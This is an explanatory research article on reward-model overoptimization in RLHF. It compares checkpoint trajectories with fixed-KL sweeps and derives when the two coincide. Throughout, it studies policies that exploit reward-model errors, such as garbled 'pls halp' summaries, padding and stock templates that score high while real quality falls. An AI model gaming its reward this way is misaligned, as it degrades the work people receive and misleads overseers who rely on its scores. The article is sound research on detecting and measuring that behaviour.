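# Checkpoints of one long run or separate runs at fixed KL coefficients: two ways to chart how policies exploit a reward model

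## What is being charted, and what are the two ways to chart it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences, in tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would pick. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. At first, higher scores go with better responses. But the reward model makes mistakes, and with enough further training the language model drifts towards responses that score well because of those mistakes, so scores keep climbing while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they study it by charting quality against how far the language model has moved from its starting point.

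Researchers can collect the points for such a chart in two ways. They can do a single long training run and score the versions saved along the way, or they can repeat the training many times, each time with a different penalty on drift, and score only the final version from each run. The two charts have the same axes and can have the same hump, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

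A reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that gives a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, by minimising

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the post, y⁺ the summary a person preferred, y⁻ the other one, r the model's score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. The mistakes can be quite mundane. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model gave the improved version the higher score in 62.6% of cases, whereas human judges chose it in 76.4%. Training against a reward model like that will tend to produce long summaries.

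The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The gold reward is the score that the researcher treats as the truth. Ideally it would come from people, but human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many studies use a stronger reward model instead and train weaker proxies on data it has labelled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this setup, as does *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which has a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

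That makes gold scores easy to obtain, but the gold model is the standard only by convention, and a falling gold reward means only that the outputs score worse by that standard. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a gold model for creative writing that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. As they point out, this does not establish that the gold model's judgements hold up on the stories a heavily trained model writes later.

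Overoptimization also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the language model does get better at earning proxy reward, but the proxy doesn't quite match the intended goal.

### The policy and the penalty

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and reinforcement learning treats that distribution as a policy. The reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning, normally already trained on example answers.

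The classic algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeats a short cycle. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A separate network estimates the expected score, and the advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. The update then raises the probability of tokens (word pieces) with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clip limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a small fraction of its value under the policy that wrote the batch, there is no incentive to move it further. The clip does not limit the total distance from the reference policy, which can grow large over a few thousand small updates.

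Restraining the total distance is the job of a penalty. The usual objective, to be maximised over policies π, is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

that is, the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL distance from the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. In practice the penalty goes into the reward of each response, as r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps responses near the kind that the reward model saw in its own training. For each β above zero the objective has exactly one best policy, the tilted policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of proxy reward over β. The smaller the β, the farther away that policy lies.

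### What KL distance measures

KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the two policies on responses written by the trained policy. For each response, the probability under the trained policy is divided by the probability under the reference policy. The distance is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over many responses, measured in nats. If the trained policy keeps only responses that make up half of the reference policy's probability, in their original proportions, the distance is log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Keeping a thousandth of the probability gives 6.9 nats, and keeping about one part in 22,000 gives 10 nats.

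KL is only loosely a "distance", because swapping the two policies changes its value. In the direction used here, it is large when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would almost never give. KL also doesn't measure whether a change matters. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal at low KL.

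Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly, since that would mean summing over every possible string. The standard estimate samples some responses from the trained policy and averages their log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and that it can be negative although the true value never is. A popular correction keeps the estimate from going negative but can have unbounded variance. Their own estimator computes the exact KL at each token, given the text sampled so far, and its variance never exceeds that of the standard estimate.

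So each point on these charts has a horizontal error bar as well as a vertical one. Raychev and colleagues, for example, had only smoothed KL values for part of their data, some of them below zero, and declined to draw any precise relation between reward and KL from them.

### One run: the checkpoint trajectory

To chart a checkpoint trajectory, a researcher starts one run at a single value of β, which may be zero, and continues it past the point where quality should peak. At regular intervals, the researcher saves the policy, has it answer a fixed set of held-out prompts, and records the average proxy reward, average gold reward and KL distance. Each dot on the chart represents one checkpoint, and successive dots show the policy after more training.

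Raychev and colleagues sampled answers every 10 training steps for about 460 steps, which usually gave 47 dots per run, counting the start. They saved the model's weights only every 50 steps, so for most dots only the answers remain. A looser variant takes its numbers from the training samples. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured KL this way and found that reward was roughly proportional to the square root of KL, which is one reason many of these charts use a square-root scale for KL.

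A checkpoint captures a policy that is still being trained, so its place on the chart may depend on settings outside the objective, such as the learning rate. KL distance also doesn't have to grow steadily during a run. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the path of ordinary RLHF on the reward–KL chart hooks back at the end because KL distance overshoots, then shrinks as training converges. Such a path passes the same KL distance twice, possibly with two different rewards.

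### Many runs: the fixed-coefficient sweep

In a fixed-coefficient sweep, the researcher picks a list of values for the KL coefficient β and does one training run for each. Every run starts from the same reference policy and keeps β constant to the end. The researcher scores only the final policy, so each run adds one point to the chart, and the points spread out because β differs between runs.

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) ran a sweep with PPO on a one-billion-parameter model. Each run lasted 75,000 episodes (one episode is one response), and they plotted proxy reward against KL distance at the end of training. Reward did not rise smoothly with KL, which they attributed to noise in training. Sweeps probably show this unevenness in general, because neighbouring points come from separate runs, each with its own random variation, while neighbouring checkpoints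 of one run share a history. A single run's trajectory can look smoother for that reason alone, so its smoothness is weaker evidence than it seems.

Each run in a sweep should end with a policy that more training would not change. The penalty grows as the policy drifts, until any further drift would add as much penalty as proxy reward. No such balance exists when β is zero. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) reports reward and KL "after convergence" for six values of β, from 0.025 to 1, but a chart of end points doesn't show whether the runs converged. A run that stops after a fixed number of episodes, such as 75,000, may still be changing. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, KL distance levelled off only under the heavier penalties.

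### Three charts from the same data

Each point, from either method, has a proxy reward, a gold reward and a KL distance, and researchers plot these in pairs. The familiar hump-shaped chart plots gold reward against KL distance, showing how real quality changes as the policy drifts. Plotting proxy reward against KL distance shows how the proxy score changes with the same drift. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward leaves out drift and shows how much of a given score reflects real quality.

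The two methods can agree on one chart and disagree on another, so a claim that they agree should specify the chart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checkpoint and the final policy from a sweep run both have a KL of 25 nats and a gold reward of 0.8, but the checkpoint has a proxy reward of 1.2 and the sweep policy 1.5. The two policies coincide on the chart of gold reward against KL but not on the chart of proxy reward against KL. On the chart of gold against proxy reward, the sweep policy appears to exploit the reward model more, because the gap between its proxy and gold rewards is wider. Gao and colleagues reported a pattern of this kind when they added a KL penalty to their runs.

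Plotting gold scores against proxy scores takes extra care because the two have no common unit until researchers impose one. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero. Raychev and colleagues used Elo ratings, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a number. They fitted the ratings separately for each judge, so a point on the diagonal of their chart does not mean that the judges agree.

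All three charts plot averages, which don't show which exploits a policy is using. An exploit is a kind of response that the reward model scores far above its gold reward. To chart exploits, a researcher must also measure the share of responses at each dot that use each one. The onset of an exploit is the first dot at which its share passes a stated threshold, such as 10%. Measuring these shares can also reveal patterns that the curves don't show. In one configuration, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories opened with the same line at the checkpoint where the gold rating peaked. This may not be an exploit by their gold model's standard, but a human who read many of the stories might disagree.

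### The hybrid that passes for a sweep

Some charts combine the two designs by plotting several runs at different β, each over its whole course. Researchers often call this common design a sweep, which is reasonable because the settings vary from run to run, but most points on such a chart are policies still in training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, plotted 22 runs with different algorithms and settings on one reward–KL chart, scoring each run every 100 steps until convergence. Raychev and colleagues plotted their five values of β in the same way.

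Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, drew both versions. Their upper row of charts shows only the final policies, at seven values of β. The lower row adds four intermediate checkpoints from each run. Both rows have fitted curves and use win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Fitting one curve to the mixed dots assumes that KL distance alone determines a dot's height, regardless of which run it came from or when. That might be true, but whether the two methods give the same curve depends on it. In the same experiments, most runs with a light penalty reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data, then declined as KL distance kept growing. For those values of β, the final dot doesn't show the best policy the run produced.

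A hybrid's main advantage is that it contains both of the other designs. The end points of its runs form a sweep, at least if the runs had converged, and the checkpoints of any single run form a trajectory.

The choice between the two methods depends on three questions. The first is whether they trace the same curve, and on which charts. The second is whether exploits that appear in a certain order during one long run, such as padding before flattery, appear in the same order as β falls across a sweep. The third is how much compute each method takes, and whether a sweep, which needs a complete training run for every point, provides anything that checkpoints from one run cannot.

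## What did the first studies find with each method?

In 2020 a team at OpenAI trained separate summarisation policies at a range of KL coefficients and asked people to judge the summaries, to learn how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. Two years later, other OpenAI researchers followed single runs with no KL penalty and fitted a formula to the results. They also varied the penalty in one short experiment, which is still the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods.

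### People judge a sweep of summarisers

Stiennon and colleagues ran their sweep against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. It was an earlier version of the one behind their final summariser, and was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons instead of about 65,000. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written themselves, and the gold reward was the share of these comparisons that the policy won. The reward model's score estimates the log-odds that a person will prefer a summary, so the researchers could also plot the share of wins it predicted, putting proxy and gold reward on the same scale.

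At small KL distances from the reference policy, people liked the summaries more as the distance grew. Further out, their actual preference lagged behind the reward model's prediction and then declined. At the largest distances, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's judgements.

The project's standard run lasted one million episodes, or about 2,000 batches, with a linearly decreasing learning rate. The KL coefficient, β, was usually 0.05, and according to the appendix on training settings, only β changed for the sweep. In a table of policies trained against the same reward model, KL distance was 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05. Halving β multiplied the distance by five, so evenly spaced coefficients may not give evenly spaced KL distances.

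Stiennon and colleagues do not report checking whether these runs had converged. Convergence would be hard to judge even in principle, because the shrinking learning rate stops a run from changing whether or not the penalty has balanced the reward. The doubt is greatest for the lightly penalised runs, which have to move farthest from the starting policy in the same number of episodes. The sweep is therefore solid evidence about the policies that one million episodes produced at each β, but weaker evidence about the policies that would maximise the objective.

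The farthest policy for which the team published samples had a KL distance of about 250 nats from the reference policy. That is 5 nats per token for a summary of roughly 50 tokens, so the trained policy typically gave each token about 150 times the probability that the reference policy gave it. Most of its samples follow one template: somebody "stubbornly postponees" something "despite tried reasonable compromise", which is "negatively effecting" some part of life "thoghtwise", and the writer wants a change, "pls halp". A reader can still tell what each post was about, such as a landlord who won't fix a fridge.

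The plea at the end may reflect a reward model bias toward requests for advice. In a separate test, the researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where such requests are out of place, and added "What should I do?" to them. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the project scored the altered version higher about two times in three. The sweep may have used a different version of the model, so the link is a guess, but the plea looks like an exploit in the strict sense. The samples come only from the end of the sweep where the exploit is at full strength, so they can't show where it began or whether the bad spelling appeared before the begging.

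### InstructGPT's sweep

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. An appendix reports how labellers rated the overall quality of responses at different values of the KL coefficient β. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

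This chart shows the same hump, but it plots quality against β itself, so it doesn't show how far each policy had moved. A coefficient of 2 presumably held the policy too close to the reference policy for it to learn much, while a coefficient of 0 left only the other parts of the training recipe to restrain it. The version of PPO used in the sweep also trains the model on ordinary text from its original training data, which pulls it back towards its old behaviour. Even with this second restraint, Ouyang and colleagues found that the KL coefficient needed tuning.

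The best values of β also don't carry over to other projects, because β is measured in reward per nat. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, it needs twice the β to produce the same tilted policy. InstructGPT's 0.02 and the summarisers' 0.05 are therefore not directly comparable, which is a good reason to plot a sweep against KL distance rather than β.

The standard InstructGPT run lasted 256,000 episodes at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, and the final policy was a moving average of the weights from recent steps. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers saw no benefit from training longer. That may mean that quality had levelled off, but a policy can keep changing while its average rating stays the same. In a second sweep, the researchers raised the KL coefficient β as far as 2, a hundred times the default, to try to stop training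 from making the model worse at some standard reading and translation tests. The model still got worse at them, and the proxy reward dropped sharply.

### One long run with no penalty

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then ran PPO against each proxy, usually with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards during training. They set the KL coefficient to zero in all but one of their reinforcement learning experiments.

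Without a penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, which Gao and colleagues call d, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Gold reward followed

R(d) = d (α_RL − β_RL log d), where d = √KL

and R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. The symbol β_RL is unfortunate. It is a constant fitted to the curve and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient β, which was zero in these runs. Roughly, α_RL sets how fast gold reward climbs and β_RL how strongly overoptimization bends the curve down.

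The shape follows from a little calculus. The slope of R is α_RL − β_RL − β_RL log d, which reaches zero at

d* = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1)

where the gold reward is β_RL · d*. The gain is back to zero at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL), which is e times d*. In terms of KL distance, the policy is no better than the reference policy once it has gone about 7.4 times (e²) as far as the peak. With invented constants of α_RL = 0.3 and β_RL = 0.1, gold reward would peak at 55 nats with a gain of 0.74 and be back where it started at 403 nats.

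Gao and colleagues could use a single value of α_RL for all reward model sizes, while β_RL shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore gives a later and higher peak. They suspect that most of the downturn comes from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

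The researchers chose the formula for reinforcement learning by trying several forms and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They checked only that curves fitted to the early part of a run extended reasonably well to the later part. They tested prediction more strictly for best-of-n sampling, in which the reference policy generates n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They settled on that method's formula, R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d), using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

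The formula also covers only one of the three charts, gold reward against KL distance along a run without a penalty. Gao and colleagues tried to model proxy reward in the same way but did not get a satisfactory fit. Proxy reward seemed to eventually grow roughly linearly with d, but it deviated enough to make predictions poor. They therefore had no equally good formula for proxy reward, which is where the penalty turned out to make a difference.

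### What happened when they put the penalty back

The exception was an experiment in which the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used the hybrid design, training the policy at several KL coefficients and plotting proxy and gold reward against KL distance throughout each run.

The gold reward curves for different KL penalties overlapped, so in this setting gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the run settle sooner and at a shorter distance, but along the same curve. Gao and colleagues describe the effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping". A researcher could reach the same gold reward and KL distance by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment.

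The proxy curves did not overlap. At a given KL distance, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised one but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. Because the penalty appeared to improve only the proxy reward, the researchers set it to zero everywhere else.

So "akin to early stopping" holds for gold reward plotted against KL distance, but not against proxy reward. This exception is often omitted. The first author's summary, posted on an online forum as leogao, mentions only that the penalty leaves the relation between KL distance and gold reward unchanged. Gao and colleagues also slip a little in a footnote, where they apply a theoretical result about varying the KL penalty to their own unpenalised runs, on the grounds that the two are equivalent in their setting. Their experiment showed equivalence only for gold reward,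 which isn't enough to justify applying the result.

The effect of this difference on the third chart, gold reward against proxy reward, follows from the other two. Suppose that proxy reward rises steadily with KL distance in both kinds of run, and that the penalised run goes far enough to pass the peak in gold reward. Gold reward then reaches the same maximum at the same KL distance in both, but the penalised policy has a higher proxy reward at that point. Its peak on the third chart is therefore equally high but further to the right. A researcher who stopped a penalised run at the proxy score where gold reward peaked in an unpenalised run would stop too early.

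The two kinds of run must also produce different policies, because two policies with different average proxy rewards can't be the same, even if their KL distance and gold reward agree. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) drew this conclusion from the higher proxy reward in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, but thought the choice between an explicit penalty and early stopping might not matter very much in practice. That view is reasonable if one cares about average gold reward, but much less so if one wants to know which exploits a policy uses.

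### How firm is the comparison?

The well-known match between early stopping and a KL penalty is less firmly established than its fame suggests. In the forum discussion of leogao's post, a reader asked whether the researchers had quantified the match. They replied that they were "just observing" that the gold curves overlap. The reader also asked how far an early-stopped policy is from a penalised one, rather than how far each is from the reference policy. That measurement would have helped considerably to show whether the two methods find similar behaviour, but the researchers didn't have the data available.

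Another reader argued that the overlap can't hold in general. If a proxy reward model were so large and well trained that it nearly matched the gold model, a penalty that raised proxy reward at a given KL distance would also have to raise gold reward, and the gold curves would no longer overlap. The reply was that there was no great answer to this, with a guess that the extra proxy reward might come from exploitation during the additional steps that penalised runs need, and might vanish with good enough reward models. Nobody had tested the guess. The argument seems right, at least for a proxy that close to the gold model.

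Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO, and they warned that this result in particular may be sensitive to them. They had some evidence that other settings did not produce the overlap, though they had also seen the overlap in other environments. PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the reference policy, even when β is zero, so the "unpenalised" run was still indirectly restrained. They did not know why this indirect restraint appeared to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

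The experiment is also an indirect test of sweep against trajectory. Only the heavily penalised runs had settled, so only their end points can serve as a sweep. These lay on the same gold curve as the unpenalised run, as far as anyone could tell by eye. For light penalties, which should carry a policy deepest into overoptimization, the experiment compares only runs that were still moving.

Which chart shows agreement seems to depend on what is varied. Changing the KL penalty preserved the relation between gold reward and KL distance, but the pattern was reversed when Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance for the same effect, so the gold curves differed when plotted against KL distance, but they looked fairly similar when plotted against proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed the same thing with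 human judges. At equal proxy reward, policies from PPO and from best-of-n sampling were of similar quality, although the PPO policies were farther from the reference policy.

### Later replications

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward as KL distance increased under ordinary PPO. The policy and proxy reward model had 1.3 billion parameters each, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Using three reward models together, or one model with three outputs, reduced the decline.

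*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) comes closer to the penalty experiment. It charts PPO against single reward models at several KL coefficients, with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong. Most of its charts stop at 150 nats, where overoptimization is already plain, though some runs went well beyond that. In a longer experiment of 10,000 steps with a small penalty of 0.01, combining several reward models kept performance near its best to the end. This shows that performance need not fall during a long run, since the fall depends on the reward model having errors that training can reach.

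Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the formula to their win rates for methods that train directly on preference pairs, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL distance. They also found that adding a length correction to the training objective changed the relation between KL distance and win rate. The gold curve can therefore depend on the training objective, even though the KL penalty did not change it in the 2022 experiments.

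Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not fully resolved. In their formula, the achievable gain grows like the square root of KL distance until that distance reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and then stops growing. Doubling the data therefore adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful KL distance, up to a constant factor. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. But they produced their policies by best-of-n sampling or by reweighting the reference policy's responses, without a reinforcement learning run. Their results therefore support the early, rising part of the curve but don't test the effect of the route that training takes, which is what distinguishes a trajectory from a sweep.

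Researchers also still run sweeps in the original sense, often without a gold standard. Brown and colleagues varied the KL coefficient to compare PPO with their own algorithm, and found nearly the same relation between proxy reward and KL distance for both on two datasets. Such a chart can show which algorithm earns more proxy reward per nat, but it can't show overoptimization, because a policy's proxy score rises whether it has found an exploit or improved.

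## When should the two methods give the same curve?

In one idealised kind of training, every checkpoint of a long run is a policy that some run at a fixed KL coefficient would end on. The two methods therefore give the same curve, whichever rewards a researcher plots. Each step of the derivation needs an assumption, and real training could depart from the ideal where any of these assumptions fails.

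### Where a sweep run is heading

Take a single prompt, and let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y. A sweep run at KL coefficient β is heading for the tilted policy

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[ π_β(y)/π_ref(y) ] + β log Z, an identity that Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, use to compare RLHF with direct training on preference pairs. Substituting it into the penalised objective gives, for any policy π,

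E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π is the tilted policy and negative otherwise. So the tilted policy is the only optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by β times the KL divergence between the two policies.

The tilted policy also has the highest proxy reward attainable at its KL distance. A policy with a higher reward and no greater KL distance would score higher on the penalised objective, which is impossible because the tilted policy maximises that objective. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, likewise treat penalising KL distance and capping it as equivalent problems. No policy, however it is trained, can therefore lie above the curve of tilted policies on the chart of proxy reward against KL distance.

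In their 2022 penalty experiment, Gao and colleagues found that penalised runs earned more proxy reward than the unpenalised run at the same KL distance. Unless measurement error explains the difference, the unpenalised run must have earned less than the maximum proxy reward possible at that distance.

The tilt, s, is defined as 1/β. As s increases, average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of proxy reward among the policy's current responses, and KL distance rises at s times that rate. The slope of the ceiling is therefore 1/s, or β units of proxy reward per nat of KL distance. Average gold reward changes with s at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy reward among the current responses. It peaks when that covariance reaches zero, because the policy's higher-scoring responses are then no longer better on average.

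If proxy scores under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formulas simplify to σ²/(2β²) for KL distance and σ√(2·KL) for the gain in proxy reward. The second formula gives the square-root relation between reward and KL distance that *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reported from real runs. The first implies that halving β quadruples the KL distance. In the summarisation sweep of Stiennon and colleagues, the factor was five, which is fairly close, though a handful of policies is weak evidence.

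### The path of an ideal run

Ordinary gradient ascent takes the step that raises reward most for a given change in the model's parameters. The natural policy gradient takes the step that raises reward most for a given change in the policy itself, where KL divergence measures the size of the change. Suppose that the policy has a free probability for each response, and that the steps are so small that training is continuous. With no penalty, the probabilities then follow

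d/dt log π_t(y) = r(y) − E_π_t[r]

so the log-probability of each response rises at a rate equal to its advantage. The average score is the same for every response and cancels when we compare two of them. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities therefore changes at the constant rate r(y) − r(y′). After time t it has changed by t times that difference, which means that

π_t(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( t · r(y) )

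At time t, an unpenalised run has the tilted policy with t in place of 1/β. For example, its policy at time 2 is the same as that of a finished sweep run at β = 0.5.

The result does not depend on treating a whole response as one choice. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves it for problems with many successive decisions, in which later rewards count for less. Müller and Cayci also note that the natural gradient doesn't depend on how often each starting situation comes up. For a language model, this would mean that the policy changes at the same pace on rare prompts as on common ones, so a single tilt describes the policy on all prompts.

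A penalty changes the reward that each response effectively earns, to r(y) − β log[ π_t(y)/π_ref(y) ]. If the policy currently has tilt s, the logarithm in this expression equals s · r(y) plus a constant. The effective reward is then (1 − βs) · r(y) plus a constant, which is the original reward scaled down. The policy keeps moving along the same curve, but at speed 1 − βs instead of 1. Starting from zero, its tilt at time t is

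s(t) = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β

The tilt rises towards 1/β and never passes it. Every checkpoint of every run, at any β, therefore lies on the same curve, and β sets only how fast a run moves along the curve and where it stops. With β = 0.5, a run reaches a tilt of 1 at time 1.39, whereas an unpenalised run reaches it at time 1. The penalised run reaches 1.5 at time 2.77 and then slowly approaches 2.

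In these ideal runs KL distance can only grow, so such dynamics can't have produced the path in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where KL distance overshot and then shrank.

### A worked example

For a finite list of responses, anyone can compute the whole curve by hand. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give formulas for KL distance and gold reward as functions of 1/β, assuming that training converges. (Their printed formula for gold reward contains a stray factor of 1/β, which has to come out before use.)

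The numbers below are invented. The reference policy mostly gives plain answers, sometimes good ones, and occasionally padded ones. About once in 10,000 responses, it produces a template, a stock phrase that the reward model scores highly but the gold standard penalises heavily.

| Response type | Share under reference policy | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.7899 | 0 | 0 |
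| Good | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Template | 0.0001 | 4 | −2 |

At a tilt of 1, multiplying each share by the exponential of its proxy reward gives weights of 0.790, 0.544, 0.033 and 0.005, which add up to 1.372. Dividing by that total gives a policy with 40% good answers and 0.4% templates. Its average proxy reward is 0.44, and its KL distance is the tilt times this average, minus the logarithm of the total, or 0.12 nats. Repeating the calculation at other tilts gives the following results.

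| Tilt: time in an unpenalised run, or 1/β in a sweep | β of the matching sweep run | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (reference policy) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.24 | −1.32 | 6.66 |

A researcher could fill in this table by scoring checkpoints from one unpenalised run at times 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, or by scoring the policies from four separate runs. The policies are identical, so all measurements of them are identical too, including the order in which exploits appear.

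Gold reward peaks at about 0.47, at a tilt near 1.55 and a KL distance of 0.41 nats. The templates' share rises from 2% at a tilt of 1.5 to 11% at 2 and 76% at 3. With further tilting, the share approaches 100% and the KL distance approaches 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000. This exploit can't push the KL distance any higher, however bad the template is.

The two methods trace the same curve, but their points can fall at different places on it. A sweep at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.33 would miss the peak, and its best policy would have a gold reward of 0.40. But the run at β = 0.5 passes the peak at about time 3 before settling at 0.35. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern in their lightly penalised runs.

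### Why the match is exact here and only close in statistics

The general form of this result long predates RLHF. In *Hessian Riemannian gradient flows in convex programming*, Alvarez, Bolte and Brahic (2004) showed that continuous training for time t ends exactly at the optimum for a penalty of strength 1/t when two conditions hold. First, the objective must be linear. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities because it is the sum of each probability times a fixed score. Second, the algorithm must measure its steps the same way the penalty measures distance, which here is by KL divergence.

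Alvarez and colleagues also showed that the steps don't have to be tiny. Suppose each step exactly maximizes reward minus a penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy, instead of from the reference policy. Each step then multiplies every probability by exp(μ · r(y)), where μ is the step size, and rescales. Two steps of 0.5 have the same effect as one step of 1, so large steps give the same curve as small ones, provided the algorithm solves each one exactly.

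Early stopping in statistics is the more familiar case, and it satisfies only the second condition. Ridge regression fits a linear prediction rule by least squares, with a penalty of λ times the squared size of the coefficients. One can instead run gradient descent from zero on the least-squares error without the penalty, and stop early. The penalty and the algorithm both use ordinary distance, but squared error is a curved function of the coefficients, so the two methods follow different paths.

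*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) calculates how much early stopping and ridge regression differ. In a direction where the data have variance v, ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the unpenalised fit, and continuous gradient descent stopped at time t keeps 1 − exp(−tv). If λ = 1/t and tv = 1, those fractions are 50% and 63%. With λ = 1/t, they nearly agree when tv is very small or very large, but no rule for converting t into λ makes them agree in all directions at once.

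In practice the difference is modest. Ali and colleagues proved that, with λ = 1/t, the average squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression everywhere on the path. With the best tuning for each method, the ratio is at most 1.22, averaged over a random set of true coefficients. The two were even closer in their simulations.

They also showed that each early-stopped solution is the exact optimum for a different penalty, one that weighs more heavily on directions in which the data vary little. So early stopping acts as a penalty here, but not as the ridge penalty. Qian and Qian (2019), in *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, give a geometric condition that determines when a training path follows the optima of some convex penalty, at least approximately. In RLHF, even if stopping a run early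 is equivalent to applying some penalty, a sweep over the KL penalty will trace the same curve only if that penalty is KL distance.

The guarantees weaken for other losses. *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths* (Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar, 2018) showed that the steps of gradient descent, and of a related family of methods called mirror descent, stay close to the optima of matching penalised problems. Later papers describe these results as mostly limited to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for any smooth convex loss, the early-stopped and penalised solutions at matched settings point within 45 degrees of each other, and the early-stopped solution is between 0.585 and 3.415 times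 as long as the penalised one. Wu and colleagues explain that no tighter general bound is possible, because the two paths can end at different solutions.

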